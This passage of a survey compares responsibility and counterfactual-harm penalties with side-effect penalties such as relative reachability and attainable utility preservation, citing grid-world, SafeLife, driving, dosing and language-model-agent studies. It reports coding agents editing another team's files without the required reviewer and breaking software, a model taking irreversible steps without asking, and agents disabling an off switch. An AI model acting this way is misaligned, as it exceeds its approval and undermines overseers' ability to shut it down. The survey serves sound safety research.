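In a problem this small, a designer could deduct points for unsafe camping. Herlau concedes that other changes to the reward would produce the same behaviour, but argues that the change should come from a causal analysis rather than from the designer's sense of the right answer. That argument matters more in large problems, where nobody can list the bad acts in advance, but Herlau did not test any.

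### Blame as a measure of control

An agent that learns from camera images has no ready-made variables such as "campfire" and "fire". Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, trained a neural network to pick out the changes in an image that an agent's action caused. Their score is the change that followed the action minus the average change over all the actions the agent could have taken.

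The score compares each action with the average action because two simpler comparisons fail. One is to check whether any other action would have led to a different result. By this test, an agent standing idle beside a box controls it, because the agent could have pushed it, and the same goes for almost everything within reach. The other is to compare each action with doing nothing. An agent that stands still beside a bomb about to go off loses health, but it gets no blame for the injury because standing still is no worse than doing nothing. It does get blame when standing still is compared with the average action.

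Measuring against the average makes an action's score depend on which other actions the designer lists. Suppose the agent has five actions and only one of them pushes the box, by one square. The average movement is 0.2 squares, so pushing scores 0.8 and standing idle scores −0.2. If the designer adds five more actions that don't move the box, the same push scores 0.9. A threshold can filter out small values such as −0.2, and Corcoll and colleagues used one for their images, but the score still depends on the list of actions. They call their own notion of what is normal "far from ideal".

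Many training algorithms already calculate a very similar score. If the outcome is the agent's return and the average is taken over the agent's own policy, the score is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average. In one sense, then, ordinary reinforcement learning already assigns credit and blame to actions, but it has no separate score for a particular harm.

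The network has two branches. One receives only the current image and predicts what will change. The other also receives the action and adds whatever the first could not predict. To test the network, Corcoll and colleagues kept only the pixels it had marked as controlled and trained a classifier to tell from them what had changed in the game. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms, with 1 as the best. A good method scores high for things the agent controls and low for things it does not control. The rival method identifies the parts of the image that best reveal which action the agent took.

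| Game | What changed | Does the agent control it? | Blame network | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | Agent's position | Yes | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Spiders | Spider's position | No | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clusters | Position of pushed boxes | Yes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights | Distant light | Yes | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Character's position | Yes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Skull's position | No | 0.19 | 0.20 |

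The distant light is the most useful case for assigning blame, because the agent presses a button in one place and the effect appears somewhere else. The rival has little reason to look at the light, since the agent's position already reveals its action. Results for the boxes varied widely, with an average of 0.78 and a spread of 0.37.

Corcoll and colleagues then used the network to reward exploration, giving the agent a bonus for producing effects it had not produced before. In Clusters, the agent has to push coloured boxes onto matching blocks and gets points only at the end. An agent with this bonus learned the task, an agent with a bonus from an action-predicting model learned to place one box, and an agent with no bonus failed. The paper shows these results only as learning curves.

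This bonus encourages the agent to have effects, whereas a responsibility penalty discourages bad ones. Subtracting the same score instead of adding it would teach an agent to avoid unusual effects of every kind, including useful ones, unless something else picked out the harmful ones. The network could still help find out what a robot controls before anyone writes a causal model. It would need records of varied behaviour, ideally from an agent acting at random, and few warehouses would want to supply such records.

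### Responsibility as a constraint

In Teng and colleagues' motorway-merging system, cars that are more responsible for a risk must reduce it more. The researchers trained each method in three runs of two million steps each, then tested it on 300 episodes at each of three traffic densities.

In the densest traffic, with four or five self-driving cars and as many human drivers, the new method succeeded in 31% of episodes and crashed in 4.67%. In the remaining 64%, nobody crashed but some cars never managed to merge. The method's 66.04% gain in success and 56.23% cut in crashes are relative figures, each measured against a different alternative. The gain is over a planning method with no learning, which had the best success rate of the alternatives but crashed in 45% of episodes. The cut is relative to the alternative with the fewest crashes, which crashed in 10.67% of episodes and succeeded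 in 18%.

To isolate responsibility, Teng and colleagues kept the rest of the system and gave all the cars equal responsibility.

| Traffic | Success: own responsibility | Success: equal shares | Crashes: own responsibility | Crashes: equal shares | Speed (m/s): own responsibility | Speed (m/s): equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.00% | 59.33% | 2.00% | 7.00% | 24.85 | 16.17 |
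| Medium | 50.67% | 49.67% | 2.67% | 5.33% | 22.83 | 16.73 |
| High | 31.00% | 13.00% | 4.67% | 6.67% | 21.97 | 13.90 |

Equal shares had their clearest effect on speed, slowing the cars by more than a quarter at every traffic density. This fits the idea that penalising agents for risks they did not create makes them overcautious, although part of the slowdown could come from an equal share that was too strict. The evidence on crashes is weaker. The difference in dense traffic, 14 crashes against 20 in 300 episodes, could easily be chance, and the success rates in medium traffic are almost the same.

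A car earns the system's separate reward for helping others when its action makes another car's next action more likely and that next action is good for the team. It loses reward when it encourages a bad one. Removing this term cut success in dense traffic from 31% to 2.33% and raised crashes from 4.67% to 19.33%, a much larger change than the switch to equal shares produced. Credit for helping therefore seems to have improved merging more than responsibility for endangering others did. In medium traffic, the success rate was 50.67% with the full term, 34.67% when only influence was rewarded, and 16.67% when only useful actions were.

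When the researchers replaced their way of enforcing the safety limits with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, success in light traffic fell from 88% to 30.33% and crashes rose from 2% to 22.67%. An existing method that corrects each policy update did better than the penalty, with 56.67% success and 16.67% crashes, but much worse than their own method. This favours constraints over penalties, though the comparison covers only one task at one traffic density, and methods of this kind can be sensitive to their settings.

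The paper announces a test of whether the responsibility score identifies the true source of a risk, but reports no result for it. Such a test would be easy to run in a simulator by making one car brake dangerously and checking whether its score rises. Without one, the driving results support correcting cars unequally but don't show that the score assigns responsibility to the right car. Whether it does also depends on the learned models that predict each car's risk. Teng and colleagues warn that errors in these models build up over longer predictions and that drawing more samples does not remove a bias. The cars need the models only during training.

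### Harm as a test for choosing an action

A designer with a causal model can use a harm score without any training, by calculating the score for each option and picking the best. Richens and colleagues did this for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, estimated from pooled clinical trials, that predicts how much a daily dose will reduce a patient's symptoms. The drug's effect varies at random in this model, so some patients do worse on the drug than they would have without it. The default action is to give no drug, so this shortfall is the counterfactual harm.

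The dose with the greatest average benefit is 19.3 milligrams a day. Subtracting 100 times the harm from the benefit lowers the best dose to 17.3 milligrams. With that weight, the program chooses a dose with one more unit of harm only if the dose also brings 101 more units of benefit, a ratio that Richens and colleagues consider appropriate in medicine. A dose with 0.2% less average benefit than the maximum halves the expected harm, and one with 2% less reduces it by 90%.

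This favourable trade-off is to be expected near a smooth optimum. At the best dose, the benefit curve is flat and the harm curve is still rising steeply, so a slightly smaller dose reduces harm with almost no loss of benefit. The same should hold for a robot that can adjust its speed, but not necessarily for one that has to choose between two routes.

The study did not train an agent, and no patient took the recommended doses. The harm figures also depend on an assumption that no one can check with trial data. The model assumes that each patient has a random error, separate from the variation in the drug's effect, that is the same at every dose and so cancels out when the program compares a dose with no drug. If part of that error changed with the dose, the expected harm would be higher.

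Richens and colleagues also compare penalising harm with penalising risk, using the example of an AI assistant managing Alice's $80 investment. Her return averages $100 and varies widely. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that also penalises variation never makes the safe trade, because the trade doesn't make Alice's returns less variable. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that instead subtracts λ times the harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, either multiplies the investment by 20 or makes the safe trade. It switches to the safe trade when λ exceeds about 12, because multiplying by 20 raises the average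 return by $1,900 and does about $158 of expected harm.

They prove that for any reward that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as an outcome penalty does, some change in the environment makes a strictly harmful action the best policy, even if the agent retrains from scratch afterwards. An action is strictly harmful if some other action is at least as good for the person on average and does less harm. The proof assumes that the person's preferences depend to some degree on the outcome and not just on the agent's action. An agent that maximises utility minus λ times the harm never chooses a strictly harmful action, for any λ above 0.

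Suppose two treatments for a deadly disease each save 80% of patients, but Treatment 2 kills some who would have recovered untreated. To steer the agent away from Treatment 2, a designer gives 1 point for a recovery, 0 for a death after Treatment 1 and −0.5 for a death after Treatment 2. Treatment 1 then averages 0.8 points and Treatment 2 averages 0.7, so the agent chooses Treatment 1. If the patients or the drugs later change so that Treatment 1 kills patients who would have recovered untreated and Treatment 2 no longer does, both survival rates are still 80%, so the average scores and the agent's choice stay the same. Retraining does not help because the designer's judgement about which treatment is harmful is built into the reward, which has not changed.

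The guarantee for the harm-based objective has limited practical use because it assumes that the agent has the correct causal model of the changed environment. Survival rates alone do not determine how many deaths count as harm, just as they do not determine the overlap between allergy and natural recovery. An agent that kept using its old causal model after the swap would make the same mistake as the agent with the fixed reward. The theorem also shows only that some damaging change exists, not that such changes are common.

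### Language-model agents

Two studies from October 2026 tested ways to make language-model agents do less damage, but neither scored its agents by degree of responsibility, blame or counterfactual harm.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of AI coding agents work on separate tasks in a shared set of files. One agent's task needed a change to a file that the other owned. A reviewer was supposed to approve such changes but was unavailable. The owner often made the change anyway, which the researchers call a favour. Some favours broke software belonging to a third team that took no part in the conversation, even though there was always a safe way to help.

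In one condition, the researchers added a penalty to the agents' instructions but did not train the models' weights on it. They told both agents that they would earn 10 points for each test their own work passed, and that everyone in the conversation would lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed. Each new task came with a running record of the losses. This is an outcome penalty because both agents lost the full amount regardless of which one had caused the damage.

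Two further conditions gave feedback with no penalty. After each task, the agents saw which of the absent team's tests had failed, who had changed the shared files, and which files caused the failures. In the causal version, they also saw which single edit was responsible. To find it, the program undid one edit, kept all the others and ran the failed test again. This but-for test misses failures that either of two edits would have caused on its own.

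Each row of the table covers 200 tasks with the model GPT-6 Luna. The numbers of favours follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmful share | Safe favours | Tasks passed by the agent needing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 43.9% | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% | 107 | 70.5% |
| Feedback | 165 | 42 | 25.5% | 123 | 83.0% |
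| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 20.7% | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours and reduced favours overall from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%. Choudhury and colleagues compared matching tasks and found two reasons. Sometimes the owner stopped helping, including in one case where its help had been harmless. In other cases the agents found a safer way to do the same thing, such as adding a separate setting for one service instead of changing the setting that every service used. The safer version often came from the agent asking for help, which would have had less reason to propose it if only the owner had been penalised.

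Causal feedback prevented almost as much harm as the penalty, and the agents helped each other more than they did without either. Simpler feedback, without the causal check, produced most of the improvement, and the difference between 42 and 36 harmful favours is small enough to be chance. The simpler feedback also named the files at fault, so the comparison measures only the value of narrowing the blame from a file to an edit. The penalty may also have worked partly as feedback, because the agents could see from its running record that something had gone wrong.

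The researchers also tried a stricter rule than any of these, telling agents to make only the changes their own tasks required. Favours stopped completely, and the agents that needed help could not finish their work. Harm also varied widely by model. With no penalty or feedback, between 25% and 75% of favours on the risky tasks did harm when the agents ran on GPT, DeepSeek or Gemini models, compared with at most 1.4% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers tested the penalty and feedback on only one model, with 20 sequences of ten tasks in each condition.

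In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained the weights of a small model. Their simulated office labels each tool by what it does, such as reading data or making an irreversible change. A program checks whether the agent asked the user before taking an irreversible step. Before training, the model took 94 such steps without asking in 498 tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it took none on tasks of the same kind, but the habit carried over only partly to tools it had not seen.

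The researchers also trained the model to avoid specific wrong actions, using three methods. None worked better than the same amount of extra training on correct examples alone. The wrong actions came from a prepared collection rather than the model's own attempts, so penalising the model's own behaviour might work better. Still, the result is a reason to compare any responsibility penalty with the simpler option of showing the agent what it should have done.

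## How existing side-effect penalties work

Designers use side-effect penalties to discourage harms that they did not name in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out a design that most of these penalties share. At each step the agent receives

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has reached, and *s*′ is the baseline, which represents how the world would otherwise have been. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s*′, and β is a weight.

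The formula contains no list of permitted changes, so only the penalty's weight, β, separates damage the task requires from damage it doesn't. A robot crossing a room may save a second by breaking a vase, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and neither can undo the damage. With a suitable β, the penalty exceeds the value of the time saved but not the reward for the omelette.

### Three baselines

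The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes that happen on their own. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, which researchers call interference.

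The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, which is called offsetting.

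*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it does so, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, doing nothing for even one step can be disastrous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

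A stepwise comparison also misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it finally breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A program simulates what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing from the start, and compares the two.

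Rollouts can penalize an agent for an action's delayed effects without giving it a reason to prevent them afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens its front door to go to a shop. Unless the agent closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the vase also breaks in the inaction baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase stays intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

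Offsetting is therefore harmful for the vase on the belt and useful for the open door. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) likewise notes that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Offsetting returns the world to its default course in both cases, but people want the vase intact, and none of the three baselines includes that information.

### Measuring the deviation

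One measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *y*, γⁿ if the quickest route takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. The unreachability measure is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), where *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline state. It gives every irreversible act the maximum score of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break one thing for its task has no reason to spare the rest.

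Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all possible states *x*:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

where |*S*| is the number of states.

For example, suppose a crate stands on a ledge, A, and a robot's task is to get it down. The floor has two open places, B and C, and a corner, D. One push takes the crate from the ledge to any place on the floor, or from B or C to any other place on the floor. The robot cannot lift the crate back onto the ledge or get it out of the corner. With γ = 1, *R* is 1 for a reachable state and 0 for an unreachable one. The robot can reach all four states from A but only three from B, so pushing the crate to B has a relative reachability penalty of 1/4. It can reach only one state from D, so pushing the crate there has a penalty of 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 for both pushes, because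 neither can be undone. If the corner earns 0.4 points more because it is quicker, and β is 1, the robot chooses B under relative reachability and the corner under unreachability.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards. These are extra goals, often random ones, that the agent never actually pursues. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the highest return the agent could get on auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent receives

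*r* − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. In the crate example, suppose there are four auxiliary rewards, each giving 1 point per step while the crate is in a particular place. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total for a reward is 10 points if the crate is in the right place from the next step onwards, and 9 if it arrives a step later.

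| Auxiliary reward for | Do nothing | Push to B | Push into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate at A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate at B | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Crate at C | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Crate at D | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Total change, ignoring signs | 0 | 11 | 29 |
| Penalty before weighting (total ÷ 37) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The two measures agree closely in this example, but AUP also penalizes gains, such as the extra point for a crate that is already at B. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that is about to be switched off becomes better able to reach almost any goal if it disables the switch. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize that. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements people want.

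The off-switch case also requires a rollout. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point per step while the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so acting at once barely changes how much reward it can get. Turner and colleagues give the unscaled penalty as 1, though their definitions seem to give 0, which makes the problem worse. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of about 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996.

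### Low impact and future tasks

An earlier proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), sets the baseline further back. It compares the world in which an AI system is running with one in which the system was never successfully turned on. The system maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is its goal, *R* its impact and μ a weight. Armstrong and Levinstein cap *u* so that no success can outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

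To measure *R*, they suggest describing the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing figures. *R* is then the largest difference that turning on the system makes to the probability of any combination of values. Because *R* is based on probabilities, it leaves out effects that nobody could foresee. For example, if the system cooks breakfast for a fickle voter who then decides a close election, the effect is large, but the breakfast hardly changed the predicted result. Choosing the quantities still requires judgement about what matters. Naiff and Goel recount an example in which a system slightly disturbs the Earth's motion and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

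Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. When the agent finishes, it gets a bonus for how well it could carry out a randomly chosen future task, which is always to reach some state. It also gets a small share of the bonus at earlier steps. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus because the agent can no longer do any task that involves the vase.

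On its own, this bonus would lead the agent to take the customer's sushi, since some future tasks involve sushi. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and give the bonus only once both agents have reached the goal. In a world without chance events, the bonus for a task is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of steps the real agent and the reference agent need.

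Suppose γ = 0.9 and the real agent could reach a state in five steps, but the reference agent could never reach it because the customer has eaten the sushi. The bonus is min(0.59, 0) = 0, so saving the sushi earns no bonus. If the reference agent needs two steps and the real agent needs five, the bonus is 0.59 instead of 0.81. This loss of 0.22 equals the relative reachability penalty for that state, and the researchers prove that the two methods create the same incentives in such worlds. They also prove that doing nothing then maximises the bonus, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Since the reference agent is idle from the start, the method can presumably still encourage offsetting.

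### Considerate agents

All these measures except Armstrong and Levinstein's depend on what the agent itself could do later. People may have different abilities and needs. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, therefore give the agent a bonus based on the returns that others can expect once it has finished. At the final step its reward is

α₁*r* + γα₂ Σ Pr(*V*) *V*(*s*)

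where each *V* is a guess at how much return somebody else could get starting from state *s*. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the agent's reward and theirs. A cautious variant uses the lowest *V* instead of the average. Another replaces *V*(*s*) with the smaller of *V*(*s*) and its value in the starting state, so the agent pays for leaving others worse off but gains nothing by helping them.

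The researchers tested the main version in a simulated kitchen where another cook arrives after the agent leaves. In each cell, the first number is how many extra steps the agent took, and the second is how many the other cook needed.

| What the agent considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / 0 |
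| The next task, as if it would do it itself | 1 / 0 | 1 / cannot finish | 1 / 1 | 1 / −2 |
| The next cook's expected return | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −2 |

In the peanut case, the next cook has an allergy, so the agent has to disinfect the kitchen rather than just wipe it down. In the salt case, an agent that considers only its own task does not put the salt back on the shelves. The agent is tall, so if it plans as though it would do the next task itself, it may put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter cook takes longer to get it. In the last case, an agent that considers the next task preheats an oven that it does not need for its own.

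Giving more weight to others, by raising α₂, does not always improve the overall result. In a larger grid world where agents build boxes, a small α₂ made the first agent return a key that the next one needed, with little loss to itself. When the researchers raised α₂ further, the first agent carried materials for the second and lost more than the second gained. The method also requires good estimates of what other people value and a common scale for their returns. In some cases it gives the agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. In the experiments, the others follow fixed policies and act only after the agent has stopped, so the results don't show how the method works when others adapt to the agent or act at the same time.

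### The grid-world experiments

Most early tests used grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time and each world tests for one side effect. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the side effect. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1 with the stepwise baseline in the sushi world, the vase world and a world with a box that the agent could push into a corner. Both scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline. Unreachability scored 0 in the box world, whichever baseline they used.

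The researchers chose each weight β for its results on a hidden measure of good behaviour, which a designer would not have in practice. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, because those penalties failed even with the best weight available.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five simulated worlds, changing one part of the method at a time. The agents had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

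| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
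| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The table suggests that the baseline and the treatment of gains matter more than the choice between states and auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it had AUP's other features. The version of AUP that passed all five used a perfect model of its world to plan nine steps ahead. The version without a model could not use rollouts, so it disabled the off switch. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world, but with λ above 1 the agent never went to its goal.

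In the 2020 tests of future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight that still let the agent do its task, so they needed no hidden measure to set it. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, counting interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins among boxes that it can push into places where they cannot be recovered.

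| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with only three boxes, because it has to track the distance from every state to every other. Using a neural network removed that limit but failed to prevent about a third of the side effects in the hardest world.

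### The SafeLife tests

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells for points, and can set off chain reactions in patterns it was supposed to leave alone. According to the paper, relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

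*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. The grid worlds had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, so learning many random auxiliary rewards was impractical and the paper used only one. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. This number has no particular meaning, but it served as the auxiliary reward. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty.

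| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

The researchers suspect that one arbitrary reward is enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. This is a considerable advance on the grid worlds, though the gains varied a lot between tasks. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with more training levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not bring the improvement the researchers had expected from the grid worlds. The results were also sensitive to the penalty's weight, and the agent stopped moving when the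 researchers raised it far enough.

They also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. In the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, it prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better, but the agent mostly earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. Computing them requires knowing the state of the world, and an advanced agent works in open-ended settings that nobody can fully observe. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, since the agent's own actions are always observable. SafeLife weakens the claim that impact measures need simple environments, because its agents learned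 from only a 25-by-25 window. But SafeLife is a game with fixed rules, and the objection remains serious for an agent that sends emails or edits files, because the effects of those actions may never appear in anything the agent observes.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a version of AUP for agents that cannot see everything. It replaces the state with the agent's beliefs about the state:

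(1/*k*) Σ |E[*u*ᵢ before acting] − E[*u*ᵢ after acting]|

where the *u*ᵢ are *k* auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose one utility is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6. If the only other utility stays the same, the penalty is 0.3/2 = 0.15. Since the later belief takes in the human's reply, the penalty may also charge the agent for learning something.

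Nayebi ranks this penalty above the task reward and below obedience, access to the off switch and honesty. He proves that an agent with these priorities accepts shutdown in a one-step game, and that the chance of failure stays bounded when the agent has learned the priorities imperfectly. The ranking removes the need to tune a weight, but it also removes the trade-off that allowed the omelette, so a designer would have to leave the eggs out of the auxiliary utilities. Someone still has to list the possible hidden states and estimate their probabilities, the difficulty Osogami raised.

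Language models can remove the need for states because they can judge a proposed action from a description. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's formula but replaces the *Q*-values with scores from several smaller models. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a safe default action. The agent picks the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times this penalty.

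After each step, the program adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the loss just observed, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.15, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.085 and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.015, so λ holds steady when about 15 steps in 100 bring a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate does not exceed the target if the default action is always safe and a large enough λ makes the agent choose it.

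They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. The table shows results from one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
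| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced reward more. In a second test, on software tasks, the penalized agent also kept bad outcomes near the target but solved fewer tasks than an agent with no penalty.

The method borrows mainly the form of AUP, because its formula uses smaller models' ratings of how ethical an action is and does not measure lost options. The program also has to count the violations each option would involve to find the safest action in the game, and a designer could use those counts to penalise violations directly. The penalty affects which action the agent chooses but is not used to train the agent. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

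Some recent work still uses the older approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that is penalized only for harmful changes, measured against the stepwise inaction baseline. For language-model agents, however, Kovalenko and Redchych report that researchers have mostly studied risky actions by testing finished models or adding external guards. One such guard, POLAR, blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It applies the idea behind the reachability penalties without training the agent to prefer reversible actions.

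## Responsibility penalties and side-effect penalties on the same cases

A side-effect penalty and a responsibility penalty can both stop a robot from breaking a vase, but they require different things from the designer. A responsibility penalty requires the designer to name the bad outcome, such as "the vase breaks", and supply a causal model. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on harm without a full model, but somebody still has to specify what the affected person values. A side-effect penalty needs no list of harms. As Overman and Bayati explain, one such penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is based on the idea that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too.

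Some side-effect penalties need no causal model either. To penalize differences from the starting state, a program only has to store that state. With an inaction baseline, it has to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, but not the results of other interventions.

### The baseline as a test of causation

The inaction baseline already partly assigns responsibility. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna explains that any difference from the world in which the agent does nothing counts as the agent's effect. This is the but-for test with "do nothing" as the only alternative, applied to the whole state of the world instead of one named outcome.

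The two approaches become even more similar when chance events are involved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and breaks a vase. If the baseline averages over both possibilities, its vase is 90% intact, so an agent that did nothing receives 0.9 of the full penalty whenever the person breaks the vase. Krakovna would rather compare the agent's conduct with what would have happened on that occasion. She suggests reusing the simulator's random seed, which amounts to keeping the context fixed in a structural causal model. She finds this unsatisfying because it is unclear what would replace the seed in the real world. A designer scoring responsibility for a real accident has the same difficulty recovering the context.

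### Six cases

The table applies five measures to six cases. Relative reachability and AUP use the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts, and their columns show the penalty as a share of the penalty for simply breaking a vase. For the other three, the named outcome is "the vase breaks", the default action is to do nothing, and an intact vase is worth 1 to its owner. The agent knows what will happen, and its alternatives have no extra cost.

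| Case | Relative reachability | AUP | Degree of responsibility | Blameworthiness | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks a vase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another agent breaks it | 0 | 0 | 0, or 1 if the agent could have prevented it | 0, or 1 if the agent could have prevented it | 0 |
| The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
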